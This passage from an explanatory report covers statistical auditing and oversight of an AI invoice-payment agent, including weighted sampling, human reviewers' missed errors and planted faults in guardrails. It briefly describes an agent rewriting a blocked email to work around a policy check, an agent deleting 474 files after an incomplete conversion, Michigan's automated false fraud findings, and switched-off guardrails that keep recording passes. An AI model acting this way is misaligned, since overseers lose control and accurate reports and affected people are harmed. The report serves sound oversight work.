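| Over $50,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New or unusual | 350 | 70 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| All others | 7,600 | 80 | 95 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8,000 | 200 | | 20 | 3 | 11 |

Staff now see about three wrong payments in an average week instead of half of one. Three errors in 200 audits don't mean an error rate of 1.5%, so the company has to correct for the unequal sampling, as with the replay corpus. Each error counts for as many payments as its weight, which is one divided by the payment's chance of selection. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a correct one, and πᵢ is the payment's chance of selection, the estimated number of wrong payments is

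Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the audited payments.

This week, the estimate is 1 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 0 × 95 = 11. The PCAOB standard uses the same reasoning in an example where an auditor examines every twentieth item, finds $3,000 in overstatements and projects a total of $60,000.

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one week. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 7,600 ordinary payments, where each error found adds 95 to the estimate. If staff had also found one error there, the estimate would have been 106. The estimate's standard deviation is about 30 wrong payments, slightly worse than the 28 for a uniform sample, so this design finds six times as many errors but doesn't measure the total any better. If the company cares more about the error rate than about finding errors, it should move some audits from the unusual payments to the ordinary ones.

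Another way to improve the estimate is to score each payment by how likely it is to be wrong, and select high-scoring payments more often within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this combination on six datasets. The one most like the invoices had 342,035 cases, of which the model had misclassified 0.44%. With 500 human labels, using both strata and scores was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, so a random sample would have needed about 3,200 labels to be equally accurate. Strata alone were 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, and scores alone were 4.2 times as efficient.

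The gain depends on the scores. On a small breast cancer dataset, selecting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though combining scores with strata still did better. With 2,500 labels on the large dataset, adding strata to the scores did not clearly help.

### Keeping some audits for surprises

Stratification finds failures sooner if they resemble what the company already worries about, but it delays finding others. The false inspections come from an established supplier and involve modest sums, so they fall among "all others". Each would have a 1 in 40 chance of an audit in a uniform sample, but has a 1 in 95 chance in the stratified one. On average, the first false invoice that staff audit would be the 95th instead of the 40th, which at five a week means 19 weeks instead of eight. If the fraudsters had started while their firm was still new, each invoice would have had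 a 1 in 5 chance of an audit.

The company should therefore choose some of its audits at random, giving all payments an equal chance. If it chooses 100 of the 200 audits this way, every payment has at least a 1 in 80 chance of being audited. No payment should have a zero chance, however safe it looks, because the weights can't correct for payments that staff could never have selected.

An even share also protects the estimate when a model chooses the cases. In *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), people mostly label the cases a model is uncertain about, and weights keep the estimate valid. But a model's uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. The cases selected using a model trained on very little data gave a less precise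 estimate than the same number of random cases.

Large weights cause this problem. Suppose a model is confident that a false inspection invoice is genuine and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of an audit. If staff happen to draw it, the estimate rises by 1,000 wrong payments. Li and colleagues mix the model's choice with a uniform one. In the simplest version, the chance of selection is

π = (1 − ρ) × π(model) + ρ × π(uniform),

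where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when past results suggest that the model's uncertainty scores are poor. With 200 audits and ρ = 0.5, no error can count for more than 80. The method is designed never to do worse than uniform sampling, although the mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples.

When staff find a false inspection, they should search for others from the same supplier and of the same type. This can uncover the whole fraud from a single case. Staff should leave the additional cases out of the weighted estimate, because they didn't select them at random.

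### Adding a model's grades

The company could also have a second model grade all 8,000 payments. The model's count of wrong payments would probably be biased, but a small human audit can correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate the average of the model's grades over a large set of *N* cases and subtract the average amount by which the model overstates the truth in a sample of *n* cases that people have checked:

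(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ).

Here, *f* is the model's grade and *y* is the human's, with 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a correct one. Suppose the model flags 60 of the 8,000 payments. In a random sample of 200, it flagged two, and staff find that only one of those is wrong. The model therefore overstates the number of errors by 1 in 200, or 40 in 8,000, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 40 = 20.

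The correction removes the bias but adds noise. If the sample had contained one more false alarm, the estimate would have been −20. The precision depends mainly on how much the model's grades vary from the human ones. *PPI++* (2023) points out that, with inaccurate predictions, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels would alone. The solution is to multiply the model's grades by a factor λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the resulting estimate in this form:

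(λ/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − λ*f*(*x*ⱼ)).

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the company can choose the value with the least noise.

For rare errors, the model is more useful for choosing cases than for supplementing a random sample. Suppose it flags 16 of the week's 20 wrong payments, along with 44 correct ones. The company could use its 200 audits in several ways:

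| Use of the model | Wrong payments that staff see, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate (true number: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 200 random audits | 0.5 | 28 |
| Correct the model's count with 200 random audits, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 43 |
| The same, with the best λ (about 0.27) | 0.5 | 25 |
| Audit all 60 flagged payments and 140 random others | 16 | 15 |

In the second row, a model that catches 80% of the errors makes the estimate worse because its 44 false alarms outnumber the errors being counted. In the last row, staff check every flagged payment, so the false alarms take up time without adding uncertainty. But if the model misses the false inspections, they will be among the 7,940 unflagged payments, of which staff audit only 1 in 57.

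Prediction-powered inference saves more work when the thing being measured is common and the model's grades track the human ones closely. According to Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a study that would need *n*\* human reviews without a model needs at least *n*\*(1 − *R*²) with one, where *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. In Kim's example, *n*\* is 200 and *R*² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. In the table above, *R*² is only 0.21, so even unlimited model grades could not reduce 200 audits below 158.

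If the agent fails to record an adequate reason for a payment in a fifth of cases, the invoice company might use this method to measure that rate. It would first need a pilot study to estimate *R*² for that question. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on which of 21 qualities they rated. A model that is good at judging explanations may therefore be poor at judging deliveries.

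*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly combine model judges with human labels in this way to evaluate AI systems. Most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next. An auditor who follows up a suspicious supplier breaks that assumption, which is another reason to keep follow-ups separate.

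### Errors that leave nothing to sample

A random sample can represent only the list it comes from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, an account from August 2026, shows how this limit can mislead a careful reviewer. An agent had collected the bookmarks from a folder of notes into a single table and deleted 474 files. The owner counted the deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes, and found no mismatches.

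That night, a separately written program found that the agent's conversion had taken only the first link from each note. Ninety notes had contained more than one, and 196 links were missing. The owner recovered them from the version history. Checking more rows would not have helped, since every row was correct and the missing links had no rows. If the owner had drawn eight of the 474 deleted notes at random and looked for each of their links in the table, the chance of finding the fault would have been about 82%. Comparing all the links by program would have been better still, because software can check completeness quickly, leaving people to judge whether the meaning has survived.

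The PCAOB standard contains the same warning. An auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones, and should start from shipping documents instead. A list of the agent's payments likewise can't show invoices that the agent lost or wrongly refused. The company needs samples from several lists:

| Source of the sample | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Payments in the agent's log | Wrong amounts, false invoices, goods that never arrived |
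| Payments in the bank's ledger | Payments missing from the agent's log |
| Invoices as they arrived by post or email | Invoices that the agent lost, ignored or misread |
| Invoices that the agent sent to staff | Needless escalations and wrong decisions by staff |
| Requests that the gate blocked | False blocks, and attempts to get round a correct block |

To use the last of these, the company has to record unsuccessful attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or worked around the policy. Agents' logs often omit retries and approvals. A missing field can also prevent an auditor from deciding whether an agent followed a rule, however many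 events the log contains.

The US government had a gap of this kind in its long-running audit of unemployment benefits. Each state draws a random sample of benefit payments every week, and trained investigators reconstruct each case. The U.S. Department of Labor acknowledged in its *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program (CY 1998)* that it could not estimate all underpayments, because it sampled payments but not denied claims. The sample therefore missed anyone who had been wrongly refused all benefits. The department added denied claims in August 2001, and its *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* now sets a sample of 150 for each of three kinds of denial.

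It also matters whether people sample payments or the recipients of those payments. A sample of benefit payments includes more from people who receive benefits for longer, and a sample of invoices includes more from suppliers who bill every day than from those who bill once a year. This is right for estimating the share of payments that are wrong, but estimating the share of suppliers who have received a wrong payment requires different weights.

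### Why every week?

The number of decisions to audit depends on the error rate. In the benefits audit, states check 360 or 480 payments a year, which is only seven to nine a week. Michigan's 480 cases in 1998 gave an overpayment rate of 13.3%, with a margin of 3.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. At the invoice agent's error rate of 0.25%, a sample of 480 would contain about one wrong payment.

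Auditing more often doesn't find a slow failure much sooner unless staff also examine a larger share of the payments. Suppose the company replaced its 200 audits a week with 40 on each working day. With five false inspections a week, the first one staff saw would still be the 40th on average, and the daily audit would prevent at most about five payments by removing the wait until the end of the week. If the fraudsters sent 100 false invoices a week, the daily audit would typically find one within two or three days. A weekly audit would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, but only after the company had paid all 100. The interval should therefore depend on how much the company could lose before the next audit. It can audit large or fast-growing groups of payments daily and the rest weekly. If an agent makes only 50 irreversible decisions a week, staff can check them all instead of sampling.

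The company should audit most payments within the week, so that it can stop a continuing failure, and audit some of them again after three months, when late evidence such as stock counts has arrived. The second audit estimates the error rate more accurately, and the difference between the two estimates shows how much the weekly audit tends to miss for lack of evidence. Auditors also miss errors that are visible in the documents.

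Anthropic likewise suggests reading a sample of agents' transcripts every week. Regular sampling also shows changes over time, though slowly when the weekly samples are small. If the agent's error rate doubled from 0.25% to 0.5%, the average number of wrong payments in a uniform sample of 200 would rise from 0.5 to 1, and more than a third of weekly samples would still contain none. The company has to combine several weeks to see the change, but it shouldn't combine weeks from before and after a model upgrade as though they came from the same agent.

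Checking every week also produces false alarms. If the company tests for a rise in the error rate each week at the usual 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from a model to calculate a lower limit on the current error rate. This limit remains valid however often the company checks it. They raise an alarm when it exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The method limits the chance of a false alarm, but when errors are rare, it can still take a long time to detect a real rise.

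### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment fraud and impose penalties, often with no staff involved. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, state records suggested a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

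The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The official results of the full review are in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed:

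| Original decision | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the state reversed about 70% of the findings and was refunding more than $20.8 million. If the first 22,427 cases all belonged to the computer-only group, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining findings in that group, so the first batch was not representative.

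These percentages measure how many fraud findings were reversed, not how many people had received the right benefits. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The state also reversed some findings because employers didn't supply the weekly wage records needed to support them.

Even a very small audit could have revealed a problem of this size. If 85% of the computer's findings were unsound, a random sample of five would have contained about four unsound ones, with only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of containing none. But the auditors would have needed evidence that the system didn't have. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) is an interim report from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency on cases with some staff involvement. In it, 72% of the reversals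 concerned averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have been working while claiming. An auditor who used the same averages would have confirmed the accusation, but asking the employer for weekly wages could have shown that it was false.

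## How many errors do human auditors miss?

The calculations for the weekly audit are correct only if staff recognise every wrong payment they examine. If they recognise only 60%, a week of 200 audits in which they find no errors rules out only error rates above about 2.5%, instead of 1.5%. The company will also pay an average of 67 false inspection invoices before anyone notices one, instead of 40, and noticing one will take an average of 13 weeks instead of eight.

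An auditor's sensitivity is the share of wrong payments they flag, and their specificity is the share of correct payments they accept. A company needs both to interpret its audits. Most of the evidence about these rates comes from other kinds of work, mainly developers approving an agent's commands and radiologists looking for cancer.

### One dangerous command among many

For an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment where an agent asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the prompt.

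Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The design is a bigger limitation, because the testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which could have made them more careful or led them to assume that nothing in a test environment does real harm. Another limitation is that Anthropic makes the gate that performed best.

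The choice of commands may have favoured auto mode too. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March came from wrongly assuming the user's consent, a mistake that is harder to make if a command is blatantly dangerous and unrelated to the task. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused acceptable commands, so the experiment measures their sensitivity but not their specificity.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after a while. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who approved quickly from the start. The programmer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's argument that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands.

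### Approval in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read some requests closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

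Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could explain. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent the whole profession.

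Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

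These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which ended in serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. The pipeline could flag more auto mode sessions if it tended to flag those in which auto mode had just blocked something dangerous. Users who kept manual approval may also have been working on more sensitive systems, which could raise the manual share.

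The grading could also favour auto mode. If the grading model tends to classify the same actions as consented to as auto mode's classifier does, it will miss some of the harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. The field data show an effect in the same direction as the experiment, but they don't establish that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

### Why people miss rare errors

Auditors miss errors partly because the work is repetitive. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

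Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People make some of these misses even though they saw the target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and press one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people who couldn't change their answers missed 31% of the tools, while those who could correct their previous answer missed 10%. They had seen many of the tools but had pressed the usual key too quickly.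 But this doesn't explain the whole effect. Chen and Howe, in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), cite later work in which a chance to correct answers did not help with harder searches.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't clearly change. This shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026)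 gives a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people.

If auditors miss errors mainly because they want a lot of evidence before flagging a payment, a company can reduce misses by asking them to flag weaker suspicions. They will then flag more correct payments too.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, while only 0.25% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong. The effect may be stronger at such low rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection seemed to depend on how rare each item was, so an auditor who is good at spotting part-deliveries may still overlook false inspections if those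 are rarer.

The low-prevalence effect also appears to occur in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a test session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers in the test session, but this would be more likely to make them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain why they did better.

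### Deference to an earlier decision

An auditor usually knows what the agent decided, and can put less effort into checking it as a result. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people inspected images one after the other for rare targets. The second inspectors searched for significantly less time than their partners when they could see their partners' marks, but not when the marks were hidden. In both cases, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also cites research finding that people catch an automated partner's errors less often when they have other tasks to do at the same time.

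In the English breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed results from 1.1 million women to see whether the later reader's decision depended on seeing the earlier reader's. When the earlier reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the later reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the earlier reader saw no need for a recall, the later reader wanted to recall about 2.3% of women either way. The screening centres also differed in other ways, so hiding the decision may not explain the whole difference.

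In these data, people deferred to alarms but not to all-clears. The invoice agent gives an all-clear when it pays an invoice, so deference may be a smaller problem when staff audit its payments than when they audit its refusals. But the agent also gives written reasons, which could persuade an auditor more than a colleague's decision alone would.

### Quick approvals and careful audits

Unlike someone interrupted by a permission prompt, an auditor isn't trying to get back to another task. An invoice auditor with 15 minutes for each payment can read the contract, phone the factory and reconsider before submitting a verdict. The 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment is therefore a poor estimate of an auditor's sensitivity, and slips like those in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment should be uncommon.

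The effect of rarity is more likely to carry over, since Evans and colleagues found signs of it among experts doing their normal jobs. It may be weaker than in many laboratory experiments because auditors seldom learn immediately whether they were right. The sample also matters, because auditors have more reason to expect an error in a stratified sample than in a uniform one.

Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, although its results could be read as a case for leaving every decision to the gate. The argument for expert review is that a person may have information the gate lacks, for example that a seemingly unused database table feeds the payroll. An experiment on routine prompts in unfamiliar code is weak evidence of how well such a person would judge one important change with time to think.

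But high stakes don't guarantee careful review. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action in Wu and colleagues' survey. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, skipped close review less often for four of the seven kinds. An expert's approval is therefore worth more if the expert gets few requests and each comes with something concrete to check.

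### Correcting the observed error rate

Auditors flag the wrong payments that they recognise and the correct payments that they mistake for wrong ones. If θ is the true error rate, then

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose auditors flag 1.0% of payments, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%. The true error rate is then (0.010 − 0.005)/(0.600 − 0.005), or about 0.84%. Among 10,000 audited payments, about 84 would be wrong, and the auditors would flag about 50 of them. They would also flag about 50 of the 9,916 correct payments. The flagged share is close to the true rate only because the 34 or so missed errors offset most of the false alarms.

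The estimate is very sensitive to small changes in specificity. If auditors still flag 1.0% of payments, the true error rate would be:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 1.27% | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 99.9% | 2.26% | 1.50% | 1.13% |

If specificity is below 99.0%, the formula gives a negative error rate, so at least one input is wrong.

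The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. The invoice agent's true error rate is 0.25%, so auditors with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5% would flag about 0.65% of its payments. More than three-quarters of these flags would be false alarms. If the company believed the specificity was 99.9%, it would estimate 73 wrong payments a week instead of 20. If it believed the specificity was 99.3%, its estimate would be negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 payments that the company knew to be correct.

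Even if the company knew both rates exactly, the corrected estimate would still vary a lot by chance. With 200 random audits, its standard deviation is about 76 wrong payments a week, compared with 28 if the auditors were perfect.

The company can avoid much of this trouble by investigating each flag before counting it as an error. At 200 audits a week, that means only one or two investigations. If they remove every false alarm, the specificity is effectively 100%, and the formula becomes

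θ = confirmed share / sensitivity.

The standard deviation then falls from 76 to about 36.

The company still needs to know the auditors' sensitivity, which it can estimate with planted errors, but auditors may catch more errors in a test than in normal work. Evans and colleagues' radiologists found 88% of cancers in the test session but only 70% in normal work. If invoice auditors had the same two rates and confirmed errors in 0.5% of payments, the test-session rate would imply a true error rate of 0.57%, and the rate from normal work would imply 0.71%.

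Sensitivity may also fall as the agent improves, because auditors who see fewer errors may become worse at recognising them. Suppose an upgrade reduces the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.25%, and the share of errors that auditors recognise falls from 80% to 50%. The rate of confirmed errors then falls from 0.8% to 0.125%, a 6.4-fold drop, although the true error rate has fallen only fourfold.

The formula can't correct for a kind of error that auditors never recognise. They could miss every error of that kind if they relied on the same faulty evidence as the system, such as Michigan's averaged wages.

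### Ways to miss fewer errors

Auditors should record a verdict before they see the agent's reasons, which could influence it. A similar problem occurs in hospitals when two nurses check a dose of medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) reviews observational data in which only about 1% of these checks were fully independent. In most checks, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and checks influenced in this way did not significantly reduce medication errors. This evidence is about people checking other people, so its relevance to AI agents is an inference.

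Hiding the agent's reasons isn't enough if auditors know that the agent paid every invoice in the pile. The company can mix in invoices that the agent sent to staff, remove the labels showing what the agent decided, and ask whether each invoice should be paid. This may also make problems more common in the pile, since the agent presumably sends its more doubtful cases to staff.

A second, independent review catches more errors, but fewer than a simple calculation would predict. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two Dutch radiologists who did not see each other's decisions. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found another 82, or 13% more, and raised 530 additional false alarms.

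The first reader missed about 250 of 866 cancers, counting those that came to light before the next screening. A second reader with the same sensitivity and independent errors would have found about 178 of the 250, more than twice the 82 actually found. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet, but people also tend to find the same cases difficult. Chen and Howe cite laboratory work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

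Reviewing a payment twice also takes time that auditors could spend on another payment. If one auditor recognises 60% of wrong payments, two independent auditors would together recognise 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But with time for 200 reviews, checking 100 random payments twice would find 30% fewer errors on average than checking 200 once. The company should therefore use double review mainly for payments that it already audits in full, such as those over $50,000.

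When two auditors disagree, there has to be a way to settle the matter. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader found suspicious. Other programmes ask a third reader or a group to decide. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023) reports that earlier studies found this reduces recalls with little loss of detected cancers. A third reader or group can't catch an error that both readers missed, and the method works less well if one reader copies the other, because fewer disagreements come to light. For an invoice, whoever settles the disagreement should look for new evidence, for example by asking the factory whether the inspector came, instead of just giving a third opinion.

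The evidence for short sessions is weaker. Rules for airport baggage screening require a break every 20 to 30 minutes, on the theory that people miss more as they tire. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, tested this theory with data on 360 experts who had read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. Over 200 consecutive cases, the share of cancers they found did not decline, although the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

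These experts worked only on this task, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment had to answer prompts in the middle of other work. The invoice company should let its auditors choose their own breaks and shouldn't ask them to approve live payments between audits.

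## How do planted errors show whether the checks work?

If auditors flag nothing for a month, either the payments were correct or the auditors missed the errors. Similarly, a gate rule that blocks nothing may have had nothing to block, or it may have stopped working.

In the constructed example, the company moves its supplier records to a new database. A developer switches off the rule that compares the account number on each invoice with the one on file, because the rule would block every payment during the move, and nobody switches it back on. The gate keeps recording "no objection" for the account check, and the number of payments looks normal. The property tests still pass because they run on a copy of the gate with its standard settings, where the rule is on.

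Suppose the rule used to block six payments a year. A working rule would then have a 63% chance of blocking nothing in four weeks, so four weeks without a block is weak evidence that the rule has stopped working. The company would have to wait half a year before that chance fell to 5%. If it deliberately sends the gate a false invoice, it finds out the same day whether the rule blocks it.

Reading the logs is a poor substitute for planting errors. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and asked five language models to diagnose the faults from the logs. One type of fault replaced a guardrail's verdict with a pass. Each model could name three possible faults per run, but none identified the bypassed guardrail in more than one of 25 cases, while random guessing would have included it in about seven. By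 contrast, every model recognised at least 23 of 25 cases in which a tool had returned an error.

The models usually concluded that a run with a bypassed guardrail had no fault. Three of them also received the log of a normal run of the same task, which didn't help because the guardrail had recorded a pass there too. A better model that knew the company's policy might notice that a forbidden request had passed. But if every request in the log is acceptable, a pass from a working guardrail looks the same as a pass from one that is switched off, so to tell them apart, somebody has to send a request that the guardrail should refuse.

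### Faults planted in the software

The company can also plant faults in copies of the gate to find out whether its tests would notice them. In mutation analysis, testers run the same tests on many mutants of a program, each with one deliberate fault. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is

detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can detect it. For example, a gate that checks a supplier's approval twice gives the same verdicts as one that checks it once.

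For a test to detect a fault, it has to run the faulty code, the fault has to change the program's internal state, and that change has to reach something the test examines. Small differences between tests can therefore decide whether they detect a fault in the invoice gate:

| Deliberate fault | A test that misses it | A test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to each payment instead of the seven-day total | One payment above the limit | Several small payments that together exceed the limit |
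| Payments have no idempotency key | A retry after the first payment appears in the bank's list | A retry while the first request is still on its way |
| A missing fraud score counts as zero | An invoice with a high fraud score | An invoice with no fraud score |
| The account check is off | An invoice with an unknown account and an amount above the limit | An invoice with an unknown account and nothing else wrong |

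In the second and fourth rows, the weaker test passes because another safeguard makes up for the missing one. Xu and Tao found the same problem in their own tests, described in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026). They were testing the part of a chat interface that rebuilds an agent's conversation from incoming events, which may arrive twice, late or in the wrong order.

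In the usual validation, all eleven checks passed on a correct version of the software, and eight failed on a version with every kind of fault. All eleven then passed on a version altered so that its only fault was that it no longer recognised repeated events, even though two of the checks were supposed to test repeated events.

The repeated events in those tests had sequence numbers, and a second safeguard made the software ignore any event whose number was not higher than the last one it had handled. Even without that safeguard, the repeated event would have changed nothing, because it would only have written the same message under the same identifier. Xu and Tao detected the mutant by adding a twelfth check, in which the repeated event had no sequence number and appended text to a message.

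They then froze the twelve checks and asked for ten new mutants from a reader who knew what the software did and what the checks were called, but had not seen the test inputs. The checks detected five. Because the reader was trying to get past them, the checks would not necessarily miss half of ordinary faults. But the usual validation had not shown that they could miss so many.

To find out why, Xu and Tao compared each surviving mutant with the correct version after every step of every test:

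- Three faults never made any difference to the program's state. One mutant ignored capital letters when it compared session names, but no test used two names that differed only in their capitals. Stricter pass criteria couldn't have helped, because the tests needed different inputs.
- Two faults changed the internal state but nothing that the checks examined. One mutant remembered only the latest event, so it would have accepted a repeat of an earlier one. No test repeated an event after a different one had arrived. A new input could reveal this fault, and so could a check of the program's memory.

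To repair the test suite, they listed seven ways inputs could differ and found that the existing tests covered two. They wrote down which surviving mutant each of the other five should expose, then added one input for each while keeping the pass criteria the same. Every prediction was correct. The new suite detects all ten mutants, but they designed it around the ones the old suite missed, so measuring how good it is would take a new set of mutants.

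The invoice company should likewise have someone other than the tests' author choose the mutants. It also shouldn't assume that a rule is safe because a test is named after it. One of the reader's ten mutants had a fault in how it recognised repeats, and the only check that detected it was meant to test something else.

### Restrictions that disappear

Ordinary tests often detect a fault that makes a task fail, but they can miss a lifted restriction because it doesn't break anything. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, give the example of an airline's customer service, where the agent that answers general questions must not use the tool that changes seat bookings. If someone lifts this restriction, the agent still answers questions correctly.

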